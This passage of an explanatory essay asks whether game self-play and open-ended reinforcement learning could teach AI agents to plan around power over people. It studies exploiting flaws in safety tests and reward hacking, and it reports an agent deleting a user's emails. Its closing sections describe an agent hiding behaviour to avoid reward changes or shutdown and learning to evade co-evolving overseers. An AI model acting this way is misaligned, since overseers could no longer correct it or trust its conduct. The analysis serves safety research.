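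People also react to what the agent has learned. An employer who hears about one bribe may make the guards work in pairs, whereas a lever doesn't get stiffer because a robot has learned to pull it. The right range for ξ then depends on the policy itself. Training against other learners would give an agent some practice with such reactions, but only those of agents from the same simulator.

Errors are also harder to find in a social simulation than in a physical one. An engineer can pull a real lever hundreds of times, compare the results with the simulator's, and correct it, but nobody can rerun a struggle for control of a company.

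### Language models that play against themselves

Pretrained models already know a lot about people, so they don't have to learn all of it from a simulator. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether playing games improves these models' reasoning on other tasks. They trained the models on three text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a very simple form of poker), and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources that they value differently.

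One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. It receives a reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because moving first can be an advantage, the training program keeps a running average of results for each side of each game and compares every new result with it:

$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b$$

R is the result, b is the player's running average, and A, the difference R − b, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages what the model wrote. If the first player's average is 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, so an unexpected loss has more effect than an expected win. Without a separate average for each player, the models stopped writing out their reasoning and their maths scores fell from 35% to 12%.

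Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of maths problems and two sets of questions on science and other subjects. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
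| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play did better than imitation for all five models. Training on poker alone raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games. But only the three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained more than two points. Training on games may therefore provide much the same benefit as the ordinary training that follows pretraining.

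The choice of opponent also mattered. Training against a player that moved at random failed. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off as it learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. In self-play, the model won about half its games against a slightly earlier version of itself, and the learnability score p(1−p), where p is the win rate, is highest when p is one half.

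Liu and colleagues think the models carried reasoning habits over from the games to maths. They used another language model to label the reasoning and found that, late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. The models calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions. These figures are consistent with transfer, but they don't establish where the habits came from, since working through cases is also common in the maths texts used in pretraining.

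### Rewarding reasoning that applies elsewhere

A model can win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, which is no help in algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, changed SPIRAL's training to favour more general reasoning:

$$A_{mod} = A\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

A is the same quantity as in SPIRAL. GPT-4 reads the model's reasoning and scores it on the other two terms, φ and ψ. φ runs from 0 to 1 and is high for reasoning that would apply outside the game, such as listing the possible cases and calculating the expected value of each. ψ runs from −1 to 1 and is high for reasoning that deepens over the game, adapts to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions.

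Suppose A is 0.6 after a win. If φ is 1 and ψ is 0.5, the win counts as 0.7. If φ is 0 because the model relied entirely on facts about cards, and ψ is also 0, the win counts for nothing. A loss would also count for nothing, so training neither encourages nor discourages such reasoning.

Averaged over nine benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 36.9% before training, 41.9% after Feng and colleagues' own run of SPIRAL, and 47.2% with STRATAGEM. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition with 30 problems, doubled from 10% to 20%, but that is only three more correct answers. On another competition, the model scored five points lower after Feng and colleagues' SPIRAL run than before training, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a gain of 19 points. Results on such small tests evidently depend a lot on the details of training and testing.

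STRATAGEM also makes it harder to tell what the games contributed. GPT-4 rewards the model for the kind of reasoning that helps with maths, so GPT-4's feedback could account for much of the improvement over SPIRAL. Researchers could check this by giving a model the same feedback on its reasoning in tasks other than games.

### Writing new games

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether a wider range of games would help, so they had a language model write new ones using three templates based on SPIRAL's games. Each template contains fixed code that awards points and controls what each player can see, and the language model writes the rest.

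A generated game can run without errors and still have the wrong rules. To catch this, a second language model writes its own version from the same description, and a program plays both versions from identical starting conditions. If any outcome differs, the program rejects the game. This process produced 26 new games. Adding SPIRAL's three games and varying the rules, board size and notation brought the total to 336 variants.

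With so many variants, a model plays each one too rarely for SPIRAL's running averages to be reliable. Li and colleagues instead calculate the expected result by giving equal weight to the average result from other plays of the same game in the current batch and a prediction based on similar games. If the other plays averaged 0.5 and the prediction was 0.1, the expected result would be 0.3.

The model first imitated games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself, then practised by self-play. The researchers also trained some copies to imitate Qwen3-32B on SPIRAL's games, and others to imitate it on logic, tracking and maths problems instead of games, using the same amount of text. The table gives average scores over 13 benchmarks.

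| Model | Before training | Imitation without games | Imitation, SPIRAL's games | Imitation, new games | New games plus self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Imitating the teacher on the new games added 17 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, while imitating it on other problems added 15.3. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning how a stronger model reasons rather than from the games. The Mistral model did clearly better without games.

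Games do seem to have some value of their own, though. Qwen3-4B-Base did better at maths after imitating games than after imitating the other problems, even though 43% of those were competition maths. Variety also helped, as the model's average score rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23, using the same number of recorded games.

The largest gains were in logic and in keeping track of a changing situation, and the smallest were in knowledge. None of the 13 benchmarks requires the model to deal with other people. The closest are MMLU-Pro, which includes exam questions on subjects such as psychology and law, and Web of Lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.

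### Did the games teach anything new?

Game training may bring out abilities that a model already had but seldom used. If so, other training might do the same, even if it contains no useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with several different rewards, then tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

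| What earned a reward in training | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched a wrong solution | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards given at random, regardless of whether an answer was right, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Rewards like these mostly did not help Llama and OLMo 2 models, which suggests that the effect depends on what a model learned in pretraining.

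The Qwen model often reasons by writing code, though it cannot run the code. Before the extra training, it did this in 65% of its answers. It got 60.9% of those answers right, but only 28.0% of the others. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, it used code in about 90% or more of its answers. But even if it had used code every time with the same accuracy, its overall score would have risen by only 11.5 points, from 49.4% to 60.9%. The shift towards code can therefore explain only part of the gain.

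In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards could strengthen an existing habit because their algorithm limits how far each update can change the model. They argue that this limit favours responses the model was already likely to give.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) think the main cause is that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a newer test, Qwen couldn't complete any of the problems this way. When the researchers trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, only rewards for correct answers brought steady improvement.

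Memorised tests can't explain every case, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used generated problems to compare two saved versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved to more task-focused text. They trained both on the same set of answers with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. The later version had learned something that made it easier to improve, even though the rewards gave no information about which answers were correct.

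Mao and colleagues then replaced the maths questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised a model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run ever scored above 23%. The model could apparently improve by practising a way of responding, without solving any problems.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the cause of these gains an open question, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and training settings.

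This matters for the game experiments because game training can also change how a model responds. STRATAGEM's game prompts and its maths tests both ask the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, so the model may improve at maths partly by practising that instruction. SPIRAL and GameSmith included controls for several alternative explanations:

| Alternative explanation | Control | Result |
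|---|---|---|
| The model only learned the answer format | Li and colleagues kept the game prompts and moves but removed the reasoning | Scores fell for all four models |
| Any reasoning by a stronger model would help as much | Li and colleagues used problems without games | Somewhat smaller gains for three models, a larger gain for Mistral |
| Copying good play is enough | Liu and colleagues trained models on expert games | Smaller gains than from self-play |
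| Even uninformative rewards would help | Liu and colleagues used an opponent that moved at random | Training failed |

The random opponent is a weak test of the last explanation because good moves still win more often against it, so the rewards aren't random. A closer test would keep self-play but decide the winner by a coin toss. Feng and colleagues compare STRATAGEM mainly with the untrained model, SPIRAL and a version without ψ, none of which separates new abilities from ones the model already had. The random-reward results may also apply less to the game papers, which mostly use Qwen3 models rather than Qwen2.5.

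Even if games only bring out existing abilities, they could still matter for strategic awareness. If noughts and crosses can lead a model to use more of its mathematical ability, games about control might lead a pretrained agent to use more of what it has read about power when it plans. An agent trained from scratch has no such knowledge to bring out, so we can't tell from the gains in these experiments whether it could learn about human power from games.

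### Whether exploiting flaws becomes a habit

The seekers in the hide-and-seek environment learned to ride boxes because a quirk of the simulator allowed it. An agent rewarded for many such tricks might start looking for flaws wherever it works, including in its developers' safety tests. In that case, its tendency to look for flaws would have transferred, even if riding boxes was useless outside the game.

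Liu and colleagues saw no significant cases of models winning by exploiting faults in SPIRAL's games, though they expect the risk to grow in more complex environments. Their tests of maths and general reasoning don't show how a model would behave if it found a flaw in a real task.

Jagadeesh and colleagues reduced cheating on coding tasks by rewarding good behaviour in conversations about health, which suggests that dispositions can transfer between very different tasks. A habit of exploiting flaws learned in games might transfer in a similar way, but the experiment is only indirect evidence for this because it rewarded good behaviour in conversations, not cheating in games.

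Training can strengthen a habit unrelated to the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, the rewards did not favour code, but they still made a model write more of it. An increase in cheating after game training would therefore not show that the games had taught it. A better experiment would train two copies of a model on the same games, leaving a scoring flaw in place for one copy and repairing it for the other. Both copies would then do an office task that they could fake. If the copy trained with the flaw cheated more often, the flaw would be the likely cause.

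### From negotiation games to real negotiation

SPIRAL includes a test closer to social skill than maths is. The models played Truth and Deception, a game about misleading an opponent, against Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of them had trained on this game.

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% |
| Instruction-trained model with no game training | 75.5% |
| Trained on noughts and crosses | 79.9% |
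| Trained on Kuhn poker | 81.6% |
| Trained on Simple Negotiation | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three games | 84.0% |

Practice in negotiation seems to have added little. Training on noughts and crosses, which involves no bargaining or persuasion, produced more than nine-tenths of the gain from training on Simple Negotiation. When the three specialists played Truth and Deception against one another, the negotiation specialist had only a slight advantage, winning 55.8% of its games. Most of the improvement probably came from better general reasoning or more reliable instruction following.

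STRATAGEM had a slightly higher win rate than SPIRAL at the same game, 0.80 compared with 0.72. But each model played only ten matches, so the difference is less than one match.

Feng and colleagues also describe a negotiation in which the untrained model mostly added up the value of its goods, while the STRATAGEM model considered what its opponent wanted and compared the latest offer with an earlier one. The STRATAGEM model's reasoning looks more like reasoning about another person, but like the poker agents' notes, it may not have affected the model's next move.

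SPIRAL, STRATAGEM and GameSmith all train models on two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Real negotiations often leave both sides better off, and the two sides may have to work together for years afterwards. A model trained only on these games isn't rewarded for learning when a concession will win someone's trust. It also can't learn to build a coalition against a third player.

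Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances, involves more of these skills. Liu and colleagues cite Cicero, a 2022 system that reached human-level play by combining a language model with a separate planning algorithm. But its developers designed it to win at Diplomacy, where every player knows from the rules what the others are trying to achieve and what moves they can make. In a real organisation, an agent would have to find these things out.

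Researchers could test transfer more directly by training one copy of a model on negotiation games and another on noughts and crosses for the same length of time. Both copies would then negotiate supply contracts with people from companies they knew nothing about. To do well, the copies would have to find out who could approve a deal, what that person cared about and whether the company was likely to keep its promises. If the copy trained on negotiation got better terms, better general reasoning would be a less likely explanation, because the other copy had also practised reasoning in a game.

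## Whether more open-ended training leads to strategic awareness

None of the from-scratch learners in hide-and-seek, XLand or Minecraft learned what power over people is good for. Anyone who expects a later one to do so has to argue from what larger and richer training would add. The best case for it has four premises:

1. Training keeps producing new challenges that the agent can learn from.
2. As training grows, more of these challenges turn on controlling what others can do.
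3. An agent meets such challenges better by representing power than by collecting separate habits.
4. The representation comes to cover real humans.

Richer worlds seem to keep producing new challenges for longer, as more varied terrain did for POET, and language models can now write environments that no developer planned. But it is still unclear whether even these worlds avoid the plateau.

XLand is the best evidence for the claim about control. DeepMind's filter chose games by score alone, yet the games it accepted became more competitive as the agents improved. This is probably because terrain and objects stay the same once an agent has mastered them, while rivals keep improving. However, an environment can only produce the kinds of competition that its rules allow. XLand's agents competed over spheres and lines of sight, and much more training of the same kind would not have introduced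 wages, orders or laws.

An agent can have less to learn if it represents power than if it collects habits. Suppose control can depend on any of 50 things, such as a gate, a well or the right to speak, and an agent can have any of 20 goals. It would need 1,000 habits to cover every combination. If it learned to recognise each source of control and, separately, what each goal requires, it would have only 70 things to learn. But this saving comes late, and training strengthens whatever earns more reward now, so an agent that earns enough from a few habits may never get any further. The agents that formed dominance hierarchies, for example, managed with one reaction to each of five opponents.

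Some lessons about power that an agent learns in a simulated orchard would also apply among people. For example, someone with a single supplier is easy to pressure in either setting. AdA showed that an agent can learn how to investigate rules it has never seen, but those rules all came from one generator. An agent trained only in the orchard would never learn that courts exist. Language models already know about courts, but in the transfer experiments, training on negotiation games added little to what they gained from noughts and crosses.

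All four premises have to hold, so doubts about them multiply:

$$P(\text{all four}) = P(1)\,P(2 \mid 1)\,P(3 \mid 1,2)\,P(4 \mid 1,2,3)$$

An argument can be doubtful even when every step in it looks likely. For illustration, someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument a 41% chance, or 51% if human text supplied the last step.

### Easy paths and hard paths

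Richard Ngo, whom Carlsmith credits with the idea of training planning agents alongside many other agents, has asked how often an environment leads to general intelligence. He separates the question of how much better a generally intelligent system would do in the environment than a narrow one from the question of whether training could get there by small steps, each of which improves the score.

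According to the easy paths hypothesis, many environments give their highest score to general intelligence and also make it easy for training to reach. According to the hard paths hypothesis, few environments do both, even among complex ones made up of many tasks, and most models get stuck with narrow skills. An environment can therefore give its highest score to general intelligence and still never produce it.

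The same could be true of understanding power. To profit from bribing a guard, an orchard agent has to work out what he wants, bring it to him and wait while he shuts the gate. None of these steps earns a berry by itself, so an agent that has learned only one of them gets no reward to reinforce it.

Ngo's main evidence for hard paths is the history of AI. Researchers used to think that playing chess well would require general intelligence, but then they built programs that could only play chess. The same happened with Go and StarCraft.

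Ngo cautions against inferring from human evolution that intelligence emerges easily in environments not designed to produce it. Only intelligent beings can ask the question, so they will always find that their own environment was good enough. Human intelligence may have required a rare combination of large groups, coordinated hunting, long childhoods, teaching and nimble fingers. Ngo imagines giving other species as many neurons as humans have, with no added weight or need for energy, and expects that most would get better at what they already do but few would ever reach advanced mathematics.

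One critic replied that a lack of good environments wasn't holding AI back. The critic argued that poor simulators had never kept anyone from mastering Go, and that researchers still had plenty of games that their agents played badly. Ngo answered that this doesn't settle whether better environments would bring general intelligence sooner.

Another reply was about language. Speaking is of little use until others can understand, and vice versa. The commenter suspected that such problems explain why evolution took so long to produce human-like intelligence. An AI system trained on human text doesn't face this problem. Ngo accepted the point and changed his essay. He also agreed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought, though he doubted that text prediction alone would lead to reasoning. Developers have since built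 models that reason through hard maths problems, but they added reinforcement learning to do so.

Authority, like language, depends on two habits that are useless without each other, in this case giving orders and obeying them. A population that starts from nothing would have to develop both together, whereas a pretrained agent has been trained on text about employers and armies. Human text therefore looks like an easy path to knowledge about power. The hard paths hypothesis is much more plausible for agents that have to invent institutions for themselves.

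### What became of the XLand route

When DeepMind published its XLand results in 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called the agent the GPT-1 of goal-directed AI. GPT-1 was a weak language model, but OpenAI reached GPT-3 largely by training bigger models of the same kind on more text. Kokotajlo expected a similar advance in agents after two more papers and a few more tenfold increases in computation.

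A critic objected that the test games were not as new as they seemed because the laws of physics never changed. The critic argued that an AI system would have to learn unfamiliar laws, including those of human behaviour and societies, to be dangerous. Kokotajlo replied that people and their ancestors had also evolved under a single set of physical laws, and that an AI system could be dangerous without knowing physics well. He answers the point about physics well, but not the point about societies. People grow up under many different institutions and have to learn how each one works, while XLand contained no institutions.

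AdA was the natural next step, but the most capable agents after it came from a different approach. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) explain that reinforcement learning succeeded in simulators, where a problem is closed and has one exact reward, but did not extend to open-ended problems in the real world. Human text offered examples of a huge range of tasks, so most researchers switched to models trained on it. DeepMind, which developed AdA, built its later agent SIMA 2 on one of these models.

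Kokotajlo had partly foreseen this. He also thought developers already knew how to build one system with both GPT-3's knowledge and the XLand agents' abilities. His expectation that capable agents would follow has held up better than the comparison with GPT-1, which suggested scaling up XLand itself would produce them. The change of direction is only moderate evidence against that route, because researchers turned to a quicker method before finding out how far the slower one would go.

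### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton want reinforcement learning to return to the centre of AI research. They argue that models have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could improve them in mathematics, coding and science, and that such data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. As an example of a better source of data, they give AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

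They expect future agents to differ from chatbots in four ways:

| Feature | Typical chatbot | Agent that learns from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Length of experience | A short conversation | A continuous stream lasting months or years |
| Actions | Writing text to a user | Operating computers, instruments and robot arms |
| Reward | A person's opinion of the answer | Measured results, such as exam scores, profit or heart rate |
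| Planning | Reasoning modelled on human thought | Predicting the effects of its own actions with a world model |

Agents of this kind would meet several of the conditions for strategic awareness, though Silver and Sutton don't discuss it. In a stream lasting months, an agent has time to benefit from control that took effort to gain. Many of the results it could be rewarded for, such as sales or visits, depend on what people decide. In one of their examples, a health assistant's world model predicts how recommending a gym would affect the user's sleep, heart rate and later conversations with the assistant. An agent that plans with such a model already represents how a person will respond to it.

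But this agent learns among people. Silver and Sutton note that experience and human data aren't opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and its owners are part of that experience. Their argument gives some reason to think experience can teach an agent about human power, but much less reason to think a closed simulation can.

### Ineffable Intelligence and the limits of simulators

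Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans something closer to a test of the four premises. Huang and Lin describe the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written on behalf of Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company. An agent would learn without pretraining or imitation, using only the consequences of its actions in a world built to teach it. Huang and Lin say such a system could rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology, and then go beyond them.

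Silver has given few details of how this would work. *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* reports that he plans to put agents in simulations where they would learn to achieve goals and collaborate. According to Kahn, investors valued the company at $5 billion in April 2026, which reflects their confidence in the plan rather than its progress.

Even if the plan worked as well as Huang and Lin hope, it might not produce strategic awareness. An agent in an accurate enough simulator could rediscover the laws of motion, because they are the same in the simulator as in the real world. But human institutions depend on accidents of history, so the agent could not work out that France has a president or that a bank can freeze an account unless somebody had put those facts in the simulator.

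Sutton, Silver's co-author, also doubts that simulators are good enough for the rest. He and Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, think the world is far more complex than any simulator, a view they call the big world hypothesis. According to Sequoia Capital, the two also consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

A simulator doesn't have to match the world to be useful, though. Children learn something about bargaining and alliances in playgrounds, even though playgrounds are very different from parliaments. Part of what they learn is how to find out how a new group works, which they can use elsewhere. An agent could learn this too, as AdA learned to investigate unfamiliar objects, but it would have to keep learning after it left the simulator.

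NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports Sutton as saying that most existing algorithms can't learn continually or learn how to learn, and that superintelligent agents will take several decades. He is more optimistic about catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, and calls it "totally curable".

### Buying environments for language models

Companies that train language models now use many environments. A typical one might contain a software project with a bug and tests that check whether the model has fixed it. In 2025, some people expected models to improve suddenly once companies replaced their poor environments with good ones.

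*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that better environments are unlikely to cause a jump in progress. Companies had been improving their environments all along, so those improvements had already contributed to the trend. A steady trend is made up of many advances that each look exceptional to the people working on them. The essay counts perhaps two breakthroughs in about twenty years that clearly broke the trend: large-scale deep learning and generative pretraining.

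Redwood Research still expects better environments to matter a great deal, and estimates what companies could afford. OpenAI was spending perhaps $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion. If a company put a twentieth of its budget into environments, it could easily spend a billion dollars on them. The essay equates $100 with an hour of a decent software engineer's time, so the choices look like this:

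| Price of one environment | Number for $1 billion | Engineer's time on each |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | 1 hour |
| $1,000 | 1 million | 10 hours |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 100 hours |

The higher prices are not extravagant. A model might attempt a hard programming task 100 to 1,000 times in training, at 10 cents to a dollar per attempt, so the computation alone could cost $10 to $1,000. Companies can also use an environment for more than one model.

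Progress could speed up if models began to build environments for themselves. Redwood Research expected this to happen gradually, with models helping human engineers long before they could replace them. It guessed that a model would have to complete day-long tasks 80% of the time before it could do most of the work alone, and that this was about three years away. GameSmith is consistent with that forecast so far, since its language model wrote new games only from templates that people supplied.

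The Redwood Research essay is about how fast models improve, mainly at software engineering, where progress has been steady but still fast. If that trend continued, by the essay's forecast, models would complete half of the month-long tasks in its category by about 2028. Tasks that long would give an agent time to gain control of something and benefit from it.

However, the forecast covers only tasks that are self-contained and easy to check. A program can check whether code passes its tests much more easily than whether a model has won over a reluctant colleague. If companies mainly buy environments they can check, they could own ten million in which no other agent influences the outcome. A hundred hours of work would probably be enough to build a small simulated office with a budget, a manager and some rivals, and a company that wanted to sell agents as managers or negotiators would have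 a reason to pay for it. Whether models learn to plan around power will therefore probably depend more on the kinds of work companies want to automate than on the number of environments.

### Whether developers could steer the process

If open-ended training did lead to strategic awareness, developers would find it hard to control when it emerged and what the agent did with it, for reasons Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They distinguish what the designer wants, what the process rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the reward is usually a direct attempt to describe what the designer wants, but in an open-ended process it is often a guess about what will indirectly produce it.

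Their example is evolution, treated as if someone had set it up to produce intelligence. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, which have no obvious connection with mathematics, yet it produced people who can do mathematics. It also produced people who want food and sex, which helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but who use birth control to avoid having children. Similarly, a designer might reward orchard agents for berries in the hope of getting good planners, and the agents might come to value control over gates for its own sake because it had so often led to berries.

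Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every such gap as a failure. They think much of what people value, including justice and love, exists because humans can question the drives that evolution gave them. An agent might likewise develop better aims than a crude reward gave it. But an agent that can set aside its trained aims can also abandon those meant to keep it safe.

The evidence from living systems is mixed, so it supports few firm recommendations. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can reshape what evolution has made. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia did great damage without fixing the problem they were meant to solve.

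Some of the suggested experiments would suit this question well. In one, researchers run an open-ended process for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices. If every copy of the orchard society learned to represent control over others, strategic awareness would look like a predictable result of that environment, whereas if only one in twenty did, it would look more like an accident. Another experiment would train agents in a rough simulator and test them in a more detailed one, as a practical substitute for the real world.

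Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that unpredictability follows from the definition of open-endedness. The novelty condition requires that, for an observer who has stopped learning, some later product will always be harder to predict. From this they infer that the observer will, on average, give that product a lower probability.

This last step doesn't strictly follow if error is measured in the usual way, as the negative logarithm of the probability. Suppose an observer always gives one product a probability of 50%, which is an error of 0.69, and gives a later product 99.9% half the time and 10% the other half. The average probability rises to about 55%, but the average error also rises, to 1.15. The main point still holds, because the definition itself requires growing error. But the definition applies to an observer who has stopped learning, and it doesn't concern harm, so a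 program that composed ever more surprising music would satisfy it.

A safety test can go out of date as training continues. Sheth and colleagues describe a system whose current products look safe but whose later ones carry too much risk. An orchard agent might show no understanding of power at one checkpoint and a good deal a million episodes later, so developers would have to repeat their tests throughout training.

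Their evidence from existing systems is weaker. They cite a report that an OpenClaw agent started deleting a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. The agent had run out of room and compressed its memory, which removed the instruction. This is a failure of control, but any agent that works for a long time with limited memory could fail this way, whether or not it produces anything new.

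Sheth and colleagues also argue that no open-ended system can maximize speed, novelty and safety at once. OpenClaw reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its public collection of add-on skills. Its security fell behind its growth, but more careful developers might not have faced the same trade-off.

### Open-endedness as a help to safety

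Others expect open-ended training to make AI safer in some respects. Agents that share an environment might learn to cooperate without being made to. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a longer or less restricted one, and that groups can amplify failures as well as prevent them. They are more sympathetic to using open-ended search to find a model's weaknesses, because it can generate attacks that human testers wouldn't think of. They consider this a real benefit, but think the search process itself still needs to be studied.

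Silver and Sutton see advantages in an agent that never stops learning. It could notice when its behaviour upsets people and change it, and developers could gradually correct a badly chosen reward in response to signs of human concern. They also think the time real experiments take may slow AI self-improvement. They admit that agents working alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

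Gradual correction works best on agents that lack strategic awareness. An agent that can predict the consequences of being switched off can also predict the consequences of a change to its reward. If the change would interfere with its goals, the agent has a reason to hide the behaviour that would prompt the change. Slow experiments wouldn't help much either, because an agent can practise in simulation at any speed and can influence people through messages.

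Hughes and colleagues consider open-endedness essential for superhuman AI, but they also think the dangers grow as agents train in broader simulations or keep learning in the real world. They suggest adapting existing methods that keep an agent from exploring unsafe actions or penalise it for large side effects. In the orchard, the designers could count locking a rival out as a side effect. They would need a measure of what the rival had lost, and POWER is one candidate.

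There is also an argument that safety may need open-endedness. Any fixed set of checks will eventually fall behind an agent that keeps changing, so Sheth and colleagues propose overseers that evolve along with the agent and might be open-ended themselves. This would be another autocurriculum, with the overseer as a co-player. If the agent received more reward whenever it got past the overseer, each improvement in the checks would train it to avoid control in new ways. Designers would have to ensure that the agent isn't rewarded for getting past the overseer.
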